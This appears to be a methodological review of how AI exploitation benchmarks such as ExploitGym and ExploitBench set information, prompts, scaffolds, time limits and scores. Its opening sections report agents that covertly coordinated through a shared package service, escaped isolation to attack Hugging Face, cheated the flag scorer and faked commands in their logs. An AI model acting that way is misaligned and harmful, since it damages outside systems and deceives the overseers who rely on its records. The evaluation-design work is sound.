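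OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, without the safeguards it uses in its products. It meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but they shared a service that supplied software packages. The agents found a way to use that service as a message board, and then exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's working systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July.

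According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents, which were trying to get a passing score, worked out within hours how the benchmark calculated its flags, so they could produce the right string without attacking the target. Greenblatt (2026) says this universal cheat took them under four hours. A flag calculated from a formula stops being secret once the agent knows the formula and its starting value. The benchmark should instead generate the flag from fresh randomness in each run, and the agent should not have access to anything that would let it recalculate the string.

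The agents didn't think the flag alone would be enough, because they had learned from the ExploitGym paper that a judge might check how they obtained it. OpenAI's version did not include that check, so a cheating agent could have passed. Anyone comparing an ExploitGym score from OpenAI with those of Wang and colleagues needs to know whether the check was on, because without it the score counts flags captured by any route.

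The two accounts differ about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. It classified learning about the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of them, and getting solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications closely, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate.

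Many agents also looked for ways to falsify their records because they expected a judge to read them. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 records and found faked commands or results in about 7% of them. The fakes they noticed were small tests, but they could not rule out more convincing ones that they had missed. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements could both be true, because a log can be intact and still contain false output from the agent's machine. Since a judge that only reads the record can't tell whether the commands in it really ran, the best protection is for the researchers to run the final exploit themselves on a fresh target.

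Impossible tasks contributed to the incident. In OpenAI's internal tests, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A persistent agent that can't solve a task has a reason to look for a way around it. One remedy is to let the agent end its run by reporting that the flaw seems unexploitable, and to record that as a separate outcome. This is less drastic than removing every task that no model has solved, which would also remove some that are merely very hard.

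OpenAI had an earlier warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, after finding that agents had taken control of the package service, OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. The agents found another way out the next day. Anyone running such tests should decide beforehand which alerts will stop a run, and give the person on duty the authority to stop it.

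After the break-in, OpenAI disconnected the research environment from outside networks and removed its package service. A team starting a new comparison can avoid needing such a service by installing every permitted tool before the first run.

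## What the model is told and allowed to use

On the imagined server, an agent that starts with only the network address has to find the photo gallery, work out what is wrong with it and build an attack, while one that starts with the damaged photo needs only to build the attack. The same model could fail the first task and pass the second, even with the same server and checker. A team should therefore settle the starting information, the wording of the instructions and the tools before the first run, and publish them with the results.

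### Six levels of information

The table below is ordered from the least help to the most. Two of its examples come from AutoPenBench, a set of 33 practice break-ins. According to Luo and colleagues, the benchmark often reveals product versions or even a ready-made route to the exploit.

| What the agent receives | What it still has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Find the programs on the server, pick out the vulnerable one and exploit it | Luo and colleagues |
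| Product and version | Recall or look up a flaw in that version, then exploit it | Some AutoPenBench tasks |
| CVE description | Find the faulty part of the program from a short text, then exploit it | Fang and colleagues; the one-day setting of Zhu and colleagues |
| Patch | Work out from the repair what was wrong, trigger the flaw and exploit it | Lee and Brumley; Xiao and colleagues |
| Crashing input | Turn a crash into control of the program | Wang and colleagues |
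| Step-by-step guidance | Carry out a known attack correctly | Some AutoPenBench tasks |

A patch shows where the mistake was and a crashing input shows how to reach it, so it is debatable which helps an agent more. By default, ExploitGym supplies a description and a crashing input but not the patch, though researchers can switch each item on or off. ExploitBench supplies the patch and no separate crashing input. However, developers often include a test in the patch that triggers the flaw, and ExploitBench keeps these tests. Some of ExploitGym's V8 tasks use crashing inputs taken from the same kind of test, so agents in the two benchmarks may start with nearly the same help on some bugs.

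Tools can also move an agent to a higher level. The Fudan agents start with an address, but they can often find the product and version within a few commands by using a network scanner. They don't receive the source code, though a real attacker could download it. Published results should therefore list the tools and any internet access along with the prompt.

### The argument over guidance

Luo and colleagues chose the lowest level because they think other benchmarks give the agent too much information. In their prompt, they describe the agent as an experienced tester, state that the test is authorised, and give two addresses and the goal of gaining command-line access. They object that CVE-Bench supplies the port and detailed goals as well as the address. For one program, it also explains the format of the file the agent must upload.

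They also criticise CVE-Bench for telling agents to upload a file's name and contents to a particular address, which they describe as an exploitation instruction. This looks like a misreading. In Zhu and colleagues' design, that address belongs to the checker, and the agent can send a stolen file there as proof only after it has broken in.

The rest of the criticism is fair if the test is meant to resemble a break-in that starts from nothing. Luo and colleagues argue that real testers begin with little more than network access. But an attacker interested in known flaws can study a new patch and then scan the internet for servers that lack it, so the patch is the realistic starting point for that attacker. A defender deciding how urgent a bug report is may start with a crashing input.

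Guidance also makes failures easier to interpret. On one Fudan server, an agent ran the network scanner with its default settings, missed the vulnerable database and attacked the secure remote login instead. On another, an agent searched Metasploit for "ElasticSearch v1.4.2" and found nothing, because the toolkit lists the exploit without a version number. Luo and colleagues attribute 42% of failures to mistakes in using tools, which include searches like these and badly configured exploits. Such failures should count against a model in a test of complete break-ins, but they provide little evidence about whether it could exploit a flaw once it had found it. A team that wants to measure that ability should give every model the description or the crashing input.

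### What a CVE description adds

The best-known evidence that a model's success depends on the information it is given comes from a 2024 study by Fang and colleagues. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws tested (87%) when given the CVE description, but only one (7%) without it. Both figures count a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts succeeded. Single runs with the description succeeded 40% of the time, which is the figure to compare with single-run success rates from other studies.

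Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in 5 of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them. The description may help with exploitation as well as the search, but this result could also occur if it only saves the agent the search. An agent with the description had five attempts at the right flaw, while an agent without it may have found the right flaw in only one of its five attempts. With one attempt at each of the five flaws and the usual 40% success rate, an agent would exploit one or none of them about a third of the time.

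The agent could also search the web, so the description may have led it to published accounts of the flaw. Other researchers can't easily check how much the instructions contributed, because Fang and colleagues left their 1,056-token prompt out of the paper at OpenAI's request and share it only when asked. They suspected that prompts explained why their agent did better than one built by Phuong and colleagues, but they couldn't easily check this because the details of that agent were not public.

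The description made much less difference in CVE-Bench's original results, although the published figures conflict. Zhu and colleagues give 13% as the best one-day result over five attempts in their introduction, but in their results section they give 25% for the one-day setting and 13% for the zero-day setting. Fan and colleagues, listing earlier scores, give 10% for the zero-day setting over five attempts. The best score was therefore at most two and a half times as high with a description (25% against 10%), compared with thirteen times for GPT-4 in the 2024 study. AutoGPT, one of the three scaffolds tested, did better over five attempts without the description.

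A likely reason is that a description can steer an agent away from flaws that are easier to exploit than the assigned one. CVE-Bench counts an attack through any flaw as a success if it achieves one of eight outcomes, such as reading a secret file or logging in as the administrator. Zhu and colleagues found from AutoGPT's logs that the agent could find and exploit easier flaws when it had no description.

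Some agents also had a tool that searched for flaws automatically. The T-Agent scaffold, a team of specialised agents under a supervisor, included sqlmap, which finds and exploits a common type of database flaw. Reading the database accounted for 68% of T-Agent's successes when it had no description of the vulnerability and 30% when it had one.

The descriptions were often vague, too. One says that a WordPress plugin lacks a permission check on "multiple functions" but doesn't name them. GPT-4o also solved only about five of the 40 tasks (13%), which left little room for a large gap. Faults in the original checker may have hidden some of the remaining difference. Fan and colleagues explain that in one type of task, agents were supposed to make the target contact a server, but they could pass without any knowledge of the flaw by contacting the server themselves.

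More recently, Fan and colleagues made a clearer comparison by running four models on a corrected version of CVE-Bench, with and without descriptions, using the same simple agent.

| Model | Success rate of a single run, without → with description | Targets exploited at least once in 16 runs, without → with description |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 18.3% → 26.1% | 20.0% → 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.0% → 16.9% | 15.0% → 27.5% |
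| Qwen3-235B | 14.7% → 16.8% | 15.0% → 27.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.4% → 15.8% | 17.5% → 30.0% |

The description raises the agents' success rate by 2 to 8 percentage points in a single run, but by 12.5 to 17.5 points over 16 runs. Without it, the agents mostly succeeded on the same few targets each time, so more attempts added little. The description let them exploit many more targets, though not reliably, so measuring its effect from single runs would miss most of these additional targets.

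### One prompt for every model, or one for each

Giving every model the same prompt is simple, and other teams can repeat it, but it can still be unfair. Researchers may have refined the wording based on how one model responded, or one model may need an instruction that another does not. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their single set of instructions may have favoured one model.

Unlike the other models, Claude Mythos Preview received an extra instruction file in addition to the shared prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, passes this file to the model. Mythos Preview had 37 more successes than GPT-5.5. The file may have contributed to that lead, but finding out would require matching runs without it.

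Telling a model to keep trying probably matters as well. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 often decided early that a flaw was unexploitable and stopped. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each task and succeeded 7 times, while the older Opus 4.6 spent 67 minutes and succeeded 15 times. Opus 4.7 also ran at a lower reasoning setting. Lee and Brumley tell every model that it must not give up, and Fang and colleagues gave similar encouragement. Such an instruction might have helped Opus 4.7 in ExploitGym, or it might only have made it spend longer on tasks it still failed.

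The alternative is to tune the prompt for each model, as a determined attacker would. The score then depends partly on how much work the researchers put into tuning for each model. Fan and colleagues' CyberEvolver system automates this work by rewriting an agent's prompts and other parts of its scaffold after failed attempts at a target. On CVE-Bench without descriptions, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B tied at 15.0% over 16 runs of the unchanged agent. With CyberEvolver and at most 16 attempts, DeepSeek reached 25.0% and Qwen 32.5%. The gap is only three targets out of 40, but it shows how tuning could separate models that score the same with a fixed prompt.

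For most comparisons, the shared prompt is the better main condition. The team can draft it using a model outside the comparison. If the team also wants results with tuned prompts, it should give each model the same number of tuning runs, use practice targets that are not in the test, and report the two sets of scores separately.

Prompts usually contain prohibitions too, and agents don't always obey them. Zhu and colleagues forbade attacks on the checker, but some agents still wasted turns studying it. They also forbade guessing passwords by brute force, and backed the rule with random passwords that would be very hard to guess. Technical barriers like this are fairer than written rules alone, which put the models that follow them at a disadvantage.

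### What the scaffold changes

Lee and Brumley measured the effect of the scaffold by comparing the three arms of ExploitBench. The uniform arm used the plain scaffold. In the coached arm, the model received an extra message after 50 turns without a submission to the checker, after using 75% of its turns, and whenever it stopped early. In the third arm, GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, which adds OpenAI's own prompts and controls how much of the run's history the model sees.

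For four of the models, the table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in at least one of three runs.

| Model and arm | Triggered the bug | Control inside the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, uniform | 27 | 13 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, coached | 32 | 22 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, uniform | 23 | 16 | 0 | $28 |
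| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coached | 11 | 8 | 0 | $20 |
| Kimi K2.6, uniform | 16 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| Kimi K2.6, coached | 21 | 3 | 0 | $7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, uniform | 37 | 35 | 18 | $204 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, coached | 38 | 37 | 16 | $299 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the sandbox on three more bugs than GPT-5.5 in the uniform arm, but on 14 fewer in the coached arm. Technical failures in the connection to the model ended Gemini's runs about three times as often in the coached arm, so the reversal can't be attributed to coaching alone. Mythos Preview's complete exploits fell from 18 to 16 with coaching, a drop small enough to be chance.

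Codex cut the cost of a GPT-5.5 run by about four-fifths. Lee and Brumley consider its effect on capability small, since it added the final step on only one bug. That is reasonable for the top of their scale, but the difference lower down is hard to dismiss. GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 20 bugs with Codex and 13 without it.

The results of Fan and colleagues also suggest that a scaffold can suit one model better than another. With descriptions provided, and over four attempts at each CVE-Bench target, DeepSeek-V3.1 and MiniMax-M2.5 scored almost the same in the simple agent, at 24.8% and 24.6%. In T-Agent, MiniMax scored 32.5% and DeepSeek 20.0%. T-Agent kept its own default settings, so its prompts may not be the only cause of the difference.

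Even a plain scaffold can favour some models. The Fudan scaffold keeps the last three exchanges in full and has the model under test summarise everything earlier. A model that writes poor summaries may lose track of what it has tried, even if it is good at exploitation.

In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues ran the Claude, GPT and Gemini models in their makers' own coding tools, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 in Claude Code. They did not also run all the models in the same scaffold, so their ranking compares combinations of model and tool. This is useful for judging what an attacker could do with a product as sold, but a plain scaffold gives better evidence about the models themselves. Coding tools also change with each update, so results need to include the tool's version number as well as the model's name.

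### A design that separates information from scaffold

A team can measure the effects of both information and scaffold in one moderately sized experiment. Suppose it has three models and 20 targets, each with a reference exploit. It gives the models either the CVE description alone or the description with the patch, and runs them in either a plain scaffold or the coding tool recommended for each model. Every model attempts every target three times in each of the four combinations.

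| | Description only | Description and patch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scaffold | 60 runs per model | 60 runs per model |
| Recommended coding tool | 60 runs per model | 60 runs per model |

This takes 3 × 20 × 4 × 3 = 720 runs. For each model, comparing the columns gives the effect of the patch, and comparing the rows gives that of the scaffold. The task instructions, the limit and the checker stay the same throughout. The team should run the combinations in random order, so that a change in a provider's service partway through doesn't affect only one combination.

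With a two-hour limit, the runs would take at most 1,440 hours in total, and many could run at the same time. If each run cost about $35, the average for GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym, all of them together would cost about $25,000. Adding a third level of information, such as the address alone, would raise the number of runs from 720 to 1,080.

Leaving out the combination of patch and coding tool would reduce the original design to 540 runs. The team could still measure the effect of the patch in the plain scaffold and the effect of the coding tool with the description alone, but it couldn't tell whether the coding tool helps a model that already has the patch.

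## Choosing the clock and the limit

The 720-run design gives every run up to two hours. The team still has to decide when the clock starts, what stops it, and whether hours are the right unit. Researchers disagree about the unit, and their published times don't all measure the same thing.

### When timing starts and stops

Suppose the researchers switch on the imagined server at 9:00, and the agent receives its task at 9:04. The agent's exploit first opens the forbidden file at 9:50. The agent submits the password at 9:53, the checker confirms the attack on a fresh copy at 9:55, and the agent declares that it is done at 10:10. Depending on which events start and stop the clock, the time to compromise is anywhere from 46 to 70 minutes.

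A sensible rule is to start the clock when the agent receives the task and stop it at the submission that the checker later confirms, which gives 49 minutes here. This leaves out the researchers' setup work and the final check, which an attacker would not need. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests how well agents find vulnerabilities in mobile software, has no such rule. Each agent had two hours, but recorded times run up to 134.6 minutes because some include setting up the container, replaying the attack and shutting down. The average run took about 45 minutes, so overhead of this size could easily change a ranking by speed.

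Waiting for the agent to say it has finished is worse, because some agents carry on after they succeed. In 49 of GPT-4o-mini's 100 runs in Erdem's study, the agent had already exploited all three services but continued until it reached the limit of 25 iterations, so the length of those runs doesn't measure how long the attack took.

### Anthropic's timing rule

Xiao and colleagues timed their Firefox crash tests from when the model received the task until it wrote "I am done" or ran out of tokens. They ran three trials for each flaw and plotted the fastest success. For complete exploits, they ran three new trials that started from a crashing input found earlier, each with a fresh limit of three million tokens. They added the model's fastest crash time to its fastest exploit time.

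Suppose a model finds the crash in all three crash trials, after 12, 30 and 45 minutes. In three exploit trials, it succeeds after 48 and 150 minutes and fails once. The published time would be the fastest crash plus the fastest exploit, 12 + 48 = 60 minutes. If each crash trial is paired with each exploit trial, three of the nine pairs fail, and the six that succeed take 128 minutes on average. Only one pair takes 60 minutes, and the model may never have gone from patch to exploit that quickly in a single run.

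The fastest time across trials is relevant when an attacker can start several agents at once and use whichever finishes first, though the attacker then pays for all of them. It understates how long a typical run takes, and it tends to fall as researchers add trials. The handover between the two stages also affects the result in a way that is hard to predict, because the second trial gets a new token allowance but loses whatever the model learned in the first.

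Time is also measured separately for each flaw. Xiao and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. These are the times if agents work on all the flaws at once, and one agent taking the flaws in turn would need longer.

The Windows tests used a better rule. The clock runs from launch until the exploit first gains full control of the development machine, and the success counts only if the exploit also works later on a fresh machine. The measured time excludes about two hours of preparation, in which a decompiler turned the compiled Windows files back into something closer to source code. That averages less than six minutes for each of the 21 flaws, but an attacker would have to do the same work, so the published description should mention it.

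### What fills the time

Elapsed time is the sum of the time spent generating the model's replies, waiting for the provider, running tools, and checking submissions. The invented runs below show why it helps to separate these four parts.

| Minutes before the successful submission | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Generating replies | 14 | 9 |
| Waiting for the provider | 2 | 21 |
| Running tools | 20 | 16 |
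| Checking earlier, failed submissions | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 38 | 48 |

Model A is ten minutes faster overall, but model B is nine minutes faster when waiting time is excluded. If the delay came from a restriction on the researchers' account, a customer with a less restricted account might find model B faster. With a closed model, researchers usually see only when they sent a request and when the reply arrived, so they can't fully separate waiting from generation. They can at least record failed calls, retries and any delays the provider announces.

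Running tools often takes most of the time in an attempt. In Erdem's runs, the median share of time spent generating replies ranged from 4.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 31.1% for a Qwen model running locally. The largest part of the remaining time went to a command that tried to copy the whole database, which the scaffold stopped after 300 seconds. It is fair to penalize a model for choosing a slow command that achieves nothing, but the size of the penalty depends on the time limit researchers set for each command. Lee and Brumley stop every command in ExploitBench after 60 seconds, so the same mistake there would add at most a minute.

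The computer running the tools also affects how long a run takes. Wang and colleagues gave each agent four processor cores and 8 GB of memory, but they used three kinds of host machine, so the same command may have taken longer on some than on others.

Very short times deserve particular caution. All four of Erdem's models typically achieved their first exploit after about 15 to 30 seconds, but Erdem warns that this mostly reflects network delay and polling, in which the scaffold repeatedly checks whether a result is ready. The times may also be too short because the database attack tool sqlmap saved its findings on the agent's machine, and 398 of the 400 runs reused findings from earlier runs. Erdem estimates that this saved 5 to 30 seconds at the fourth iteration, when Claude and Gemini usually achieved their first exploit, so the saving could be as large as the whole time being measured.

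### Four possible clocks

A team can measure and limit a run by elapsed time, turns, tokens or money.

| Clock | What it favours | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Fast models, fast services and quick tools | How much computing or money each minute uses |
| Turns | Models that think at length or put many commands in one turn | Speed and price |
| Tokens | Concise models, and agents that leave the work to long-running programs | Tool time and price |
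| Money | Cheap models, and providers that discount repeated text | Speed |

A token limit needs to specify whether reread tokens count, because a model normally rereads the history of the run at every turn. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to that history. If only new tokens count, a limit of three million lasts 1,500 turns. If everything the model reads counts each time, the total after *n* turns is about 1,000 × *n* × (*n* + 1), and the same limit lasts only 54 turns. Xiao and colleagues give their limit as three million tokens without saying whether it includes reread tokens.

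A dollar limit has a similar problem, because two teams testing the same model under the same limit could allow it very different amounts of work. Lee and Brumley found that connecting directly to the providers, instead of through an intermediary service, halved the cost of a run without changing the scores. The direct connection preserved the discount for text that the provider had already processed.

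### The dispute between turns and time

ExploitBench stops each run after 300 turns, or earlier if the agent runs its own code. Lee and Brumley argue that a time limit penalises a model whose provider is slow that day, and a cost limit penalises one whose provider charges more. They regard a turn as the same unit of effort for every model. They cite ExploitGym as evidence against time limits, because every model there had two hours per task but the average number of model calls ranged from 54 to 444.

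Dividing Wang and colleagues' average calls by their average minutes gives a different picture.

| Model | Calls per task | Minutes per task | Calls per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 443.8 | 103.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 375.4 | 69.8 | 5.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 289.3 | 102.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 285.9 | 66.7 | 4.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 245.6 | 118.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 174.8 | 75.6 | 2.3 |
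| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0 | 14.4 | 3.8 |

Opus 4.7 made so few calls mainly because it tended to give up early, which is unrelated to the time limit. The fastest model still made about 2.6 times as many calls per minute as the slowest, which is enough to matter. GLM-5.1 used almost the full two hours on an average task and made about 250 calls, while GPT-5.5 could have made about 645 in the same time. A limit of 300 turns would have removed this difference, although some of GLM-5.1's slowness may come from the commands it ran rather than from its provider.

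ExploitBench's own results support Lee and Brumley most strongly at the easiest stage. In runs that reached the flawed code, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 32 turns and under three minutes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 144 turns and nearly four hours, which is 4.5 times as many turns and 84 times as long. Gemini's times varied enormously between runs, so a few extremely long runs probably account for much of its average. Times differed less at the harder stage of gaining control inside the sandbox, where the six models that succeeded averaged between about 1.0 and 2.4 hours.

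The main reply to Lee and Brumley is that elapsed time is what matters to attackers and defenders. A company that installs patches within twelve hours needs to know whether an exploit will exist by then, which it can't determine from a count of 200 turns. Slow service also delays real attackers who depend on it, though those who can pay for faster access will be delayed less.

Turns also vary in how much work they include. Each contains one tool call by definition, but Lee and Brumley prompt models to "aggressively" send several independent commands in a single response, so a model that does this well gets more done in 300 turns. The amount of text that models wrote per turn also varied about threefold. A single command might only list a folder, or it might start a program that tries thousands of inputs.

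*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) uses elapsed time for a similar reason. Its agents worked on scientific tasks, where a step could be anything from reading a file to training a model further. The paper also rejects token limits because they restrict only what the model reads and writes, while running code took most of the time.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting performance as a curve over the amount of computation a model uses, which it measures in tokens. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Token counts don't depend on how busy a provider is, and they follow the model's workload more closely than turn counts do. But an agent that spends an hour guessing passwords with a script uses almost no tokens.

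For known flaws, elapsed time is the better main clock, because the practical question is whether an exploit arrives before the patch does. Turns or tokens are better for studying how a model's ability changes between versions, when the speed of the service is a distraction. The two sides disagree about which clock should end a run, but their measurements overlap. Lee and Brumley also record time and cost, and Wang and colleagues also report calls.

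### How the limit changes the result

In ExploitGym's main experiment, GPT-5.5 reached the two-hour limit on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. Wang and colleagues therefore ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 with six hours per task, leaving out the other models because of the cost. Opus 4.6 levelled off within 30 minutes at about 15 exploits. Mythos Preview added exploits quickly during the first hour and was still adding them after two hours, with no clear levelling off.

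A short limit would make Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview look closer in ability than they are. In the two-hour experiment, Opus 4.6's successes took 18 minutes on average and Mythos Preview's took 55, so a half-hour limit would have excluded far more of Mythos Preview's exploits than of Opus 4.6's. Even the two-hour limit understates what Mythos Preview can do, by an unknown amount.

The two-hour runs of all seven models solved 190 different tasks between them, and the six-hour runs raised this to 239. If the six-hour runs were fresh attempts, some of the 49 new exploits would be due to having a second try rather than to the extra time.

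A smaller experiment in *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) shows this problem. The paper tests whether agents can find business-logic flaws, which are mistakes in an application's rules about who may do what, and normally allows each attempt 20 minutes and $5. When the researchers raised these limits for ten tasks, agents succeeded eight times, but only three of those successes needed more than the original limits. Seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved. On one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol used 238 turns and $13.18, including a sweep through 10,000 identifiers, without submitting anything.

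Wang and colleagues conclude from the flat curve that Opus 4.6 lacks the sustained reasoning needed for harder targets. That may be right, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve can also level off because of the test's setup, such as a cap on turns or poor handling of a long history. In the two-hour experiment, Opus 4.6 stopped after 67 minutes on average, so many of its runs must have ended before the limit, and a longer limit would not have helped them. A team should record why each run ended, so that readers can see whether the agent stopped early or reached the time limit.

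### Setting a limit from the times of successes

In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) set a time limit so long that no run came close to it. They gave agents the patches for 100 Linux kernel flaws and asked them to crash the unpatched kernel, with up to ten hours per flaw and no limit on cost. They compared GPT-5.1 Codex Max at a very high reasoning setting with GPT-5.1 Codex at a medium one.

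| | Very high reasoning | Medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reproduced, out of 100 | 56 | 47 |
| Average time, successes | 11.9 minutes | 18.7 minutes |
| Average time, failures | 28.8 minutes | 47.2 minutes |
| 90% of successes finished within | 21.6 minutes | 39.2 minutes |
| Slowest success | 33.9 minutes | 127.6 minutes |
| Slowest failure | 70.7 minutes | 299.7 minutes |
| Average cost, all runs | $4.02 | $4.66 |

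The higher reasoning setting solved more cases in less time and at a slightly lower cost. More reasoning may shorten a run by reducing the number of attempts a model needs, and here the higher setting used fewer tool calls (130 per case against 165). But the two settings used different models, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the reasoning setting.

The limit could have been much shorter. Pu and colleagues point out that a one-hour limit would have kept all 56 successes at the higher setting and 45 of the 47 at the medium one. It would also have cut off the longest failures, one of which lasted almost five hours.

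Even this generous limit would have affected the comparison slightly. The medium setting's two slowest successes would no longer count, so the score would change from 56 against 47 to 56 against 45, and the medium setting's average success time would fall from 18.7 minutes to between 13.8 and 15.4. The average would fall even though no run had become faster, which is a good reason to give the limit beside any average time.

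One hour is also a limit for producing crashes, and exploits take longer. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox crash in about 12 minutes but needed nearly an hour for its first complete exploit, so a one-hour limit would have excluded most of its eight exploits. A team can find a suitable limit by running a few targets for much longer than seems necessary and noting when the last successes occur. The trial should include a strong model, since a weak one may stop succeeding after half an hour while a stronger one keeps succeeding for many hours. Average times also vary by chance. When Pu and colleagues repeated the higher setting unchanged, the average time for all runs rose from 19.3 to 22.9 minutes.

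### Recording all four clocks

Most tests have several limits at once, and it is often unclear which one stopped a run. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) is a good example of how to document them. It lists limits of one hour of elapsed time, one million input and output tokens combined, and a set number of messages. It also lists a nominal limit of 200 tool calls, but notes that agents reach the message cap first. A single command may run for at most 40 minutes. When the hour runs out, the checker grades whatever the agent has submitted so far.

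Whichever limit a team chooses, it should log elapsed time, turns, tokens and money spent throughout every run. For each model call, it should record the time of the request and the reply, the number of new and reread tokens, and the price. It should also record when each command starts and ends, and the time and result of each submission.

Other researchers can then apply a different limit without repeating the experiment. A run that succeeds after 71 minutes, 190 turns, 2.6 million tokens and $11 counts as a success under a limit of two hours, 300 turns or three million tokens, and as a failure under a limit of one hour or $10. If the ranking of agents stays the same under all these limits, the choice of clock matters little.

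This works only for limits shorter than the original, and only approximately. An agent told it has one hour may work differently from one told it has six, perhaps by submitting a rough exploit sooner. The instructions should therefore state the limit to every model in the same words.

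## Combining success and speed in one score

With complete logs, a team can report how often each model succeeded and how long its successes took, but the two measures can rank models differently. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 had the shortest average time to success, 18.1 minutes, but succeeded on only 15 of 898 tasks. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, taking 54.7 minutes on average. Combining the two measures into a single score requires deciding how much a delay matters compared with a failure, and the common formulas weigh them very differently.

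### What exploitation studies report

Few exploitation studies combine success and speed in one score. All 19 papers that Happe and Cito reviewed give success rates and about half give costs, but none of the measures they list combines success with time. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) found that the share of completed tasks was still the usual main measure, and that only two benchmarks gave harder tasks more weight. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025), a study of an agent that attacks websites, reports success, time, cost and tool use separately. The agent's median time was 96.1 seconds on the challenges it solved and 508.9 seconds on those it didn't, so averaging only the successful runs would leave out the ones that typically took longer.

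One recent study does define an efficiency score. Andreucci and Castiglione (2026), in *Automation-Exploit*, tested a team of agents on eight practice servers and computed a "Global Efficiency Ratio" for each:

1 − (iterations used) / (candidate flaws × iterations allowed per flaw)

The ratio is the share of the iteration budget that the agents left unused, and it has no term for success or time. Suppose the budget is 12 iterations per candidate flaw, and an agent breaks in after six. It scores 50% if it listed one candidate flaw at the start, but 95% if it listed ten and never tried the other nine. An agent that listed ten and gave up after one iteration would score 99%.

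The ratio has little to do with speed in these results. The agents' best score, 99.85%, came on Metasploitable 2, a practice server with many deliberate flaws, where they took 171 minutes, longer than on any other server. On a custom Linux server, they scored 22% and took 122 minutes. Speed is better judged from the times, which Andreucci and Castiglione report separately.

Other fields have long compared methods that are sometimes fast and sometimes fail. Their formulas also work for exploitation, but each relies on assumptions from its original field.

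### The figures that go into the scores

Let *p* be the success rate, *s* the average time of successful runs, *f* the average time of failed runs, and *L* the time limit, which is 120 minutes for ExploitGym. Wang and colleagues publish the number of successes, the average time of successful runs and the average time of all runs, so we can calculate *f*. GPT-5.5's 898 runs averaged 69.8 minutes, or 62,680 minutes in total. Its 120 successes took 5,952 of those minutes, which leaves 56,728 minutes for the 778 failures, or an average of 72.9 minutes each.

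| Model | Successes | *p* | *s* (minutes) | *f* (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17.5% | 54.7 | 112.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13.4% | 49.6 | 72.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6.0% | 51.1 | 106.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1.7% | 18.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 1.3% | 51.1 | 75.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0.8% | 22.1 | 14.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0.4% | 63.3 | 118.2 |

A run counts as a failure here if the agent didn't succeed through the assigned flaw. Failures include 90 runs in which GPT-5.5 captured the flag another way and 69 in which Mythos Preview did, so a short failed run doesn't always mean the agent gave up.

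### Success rate divided by time

The simplest combination is *p*/*s*, the success rate divided by the average time a success takes. Psychologists use its reciprocal, *s*/*p*, which they call the inverse efficiency score, for experiments in which people answer quickly but make some mistakes. Lower values of *s*/*p* are better. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview scores 313 minutes and GPT-5.5 scores 371 minutes.

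The formula ignores how long the failures took. Researchers who benchmark optimisation programs, which search for the best solution to a mathematical problem, call the same ratio SP1. *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) explains that SP1 assumes failed runs last as long as successful ones on average. That may be close enough in an experiment where every answer takes a second or two. The assumption did not hold in ExploitGym, where Mythos Preview's failures took twice as long as its successes and Opus 4.7's took less time than its successes.

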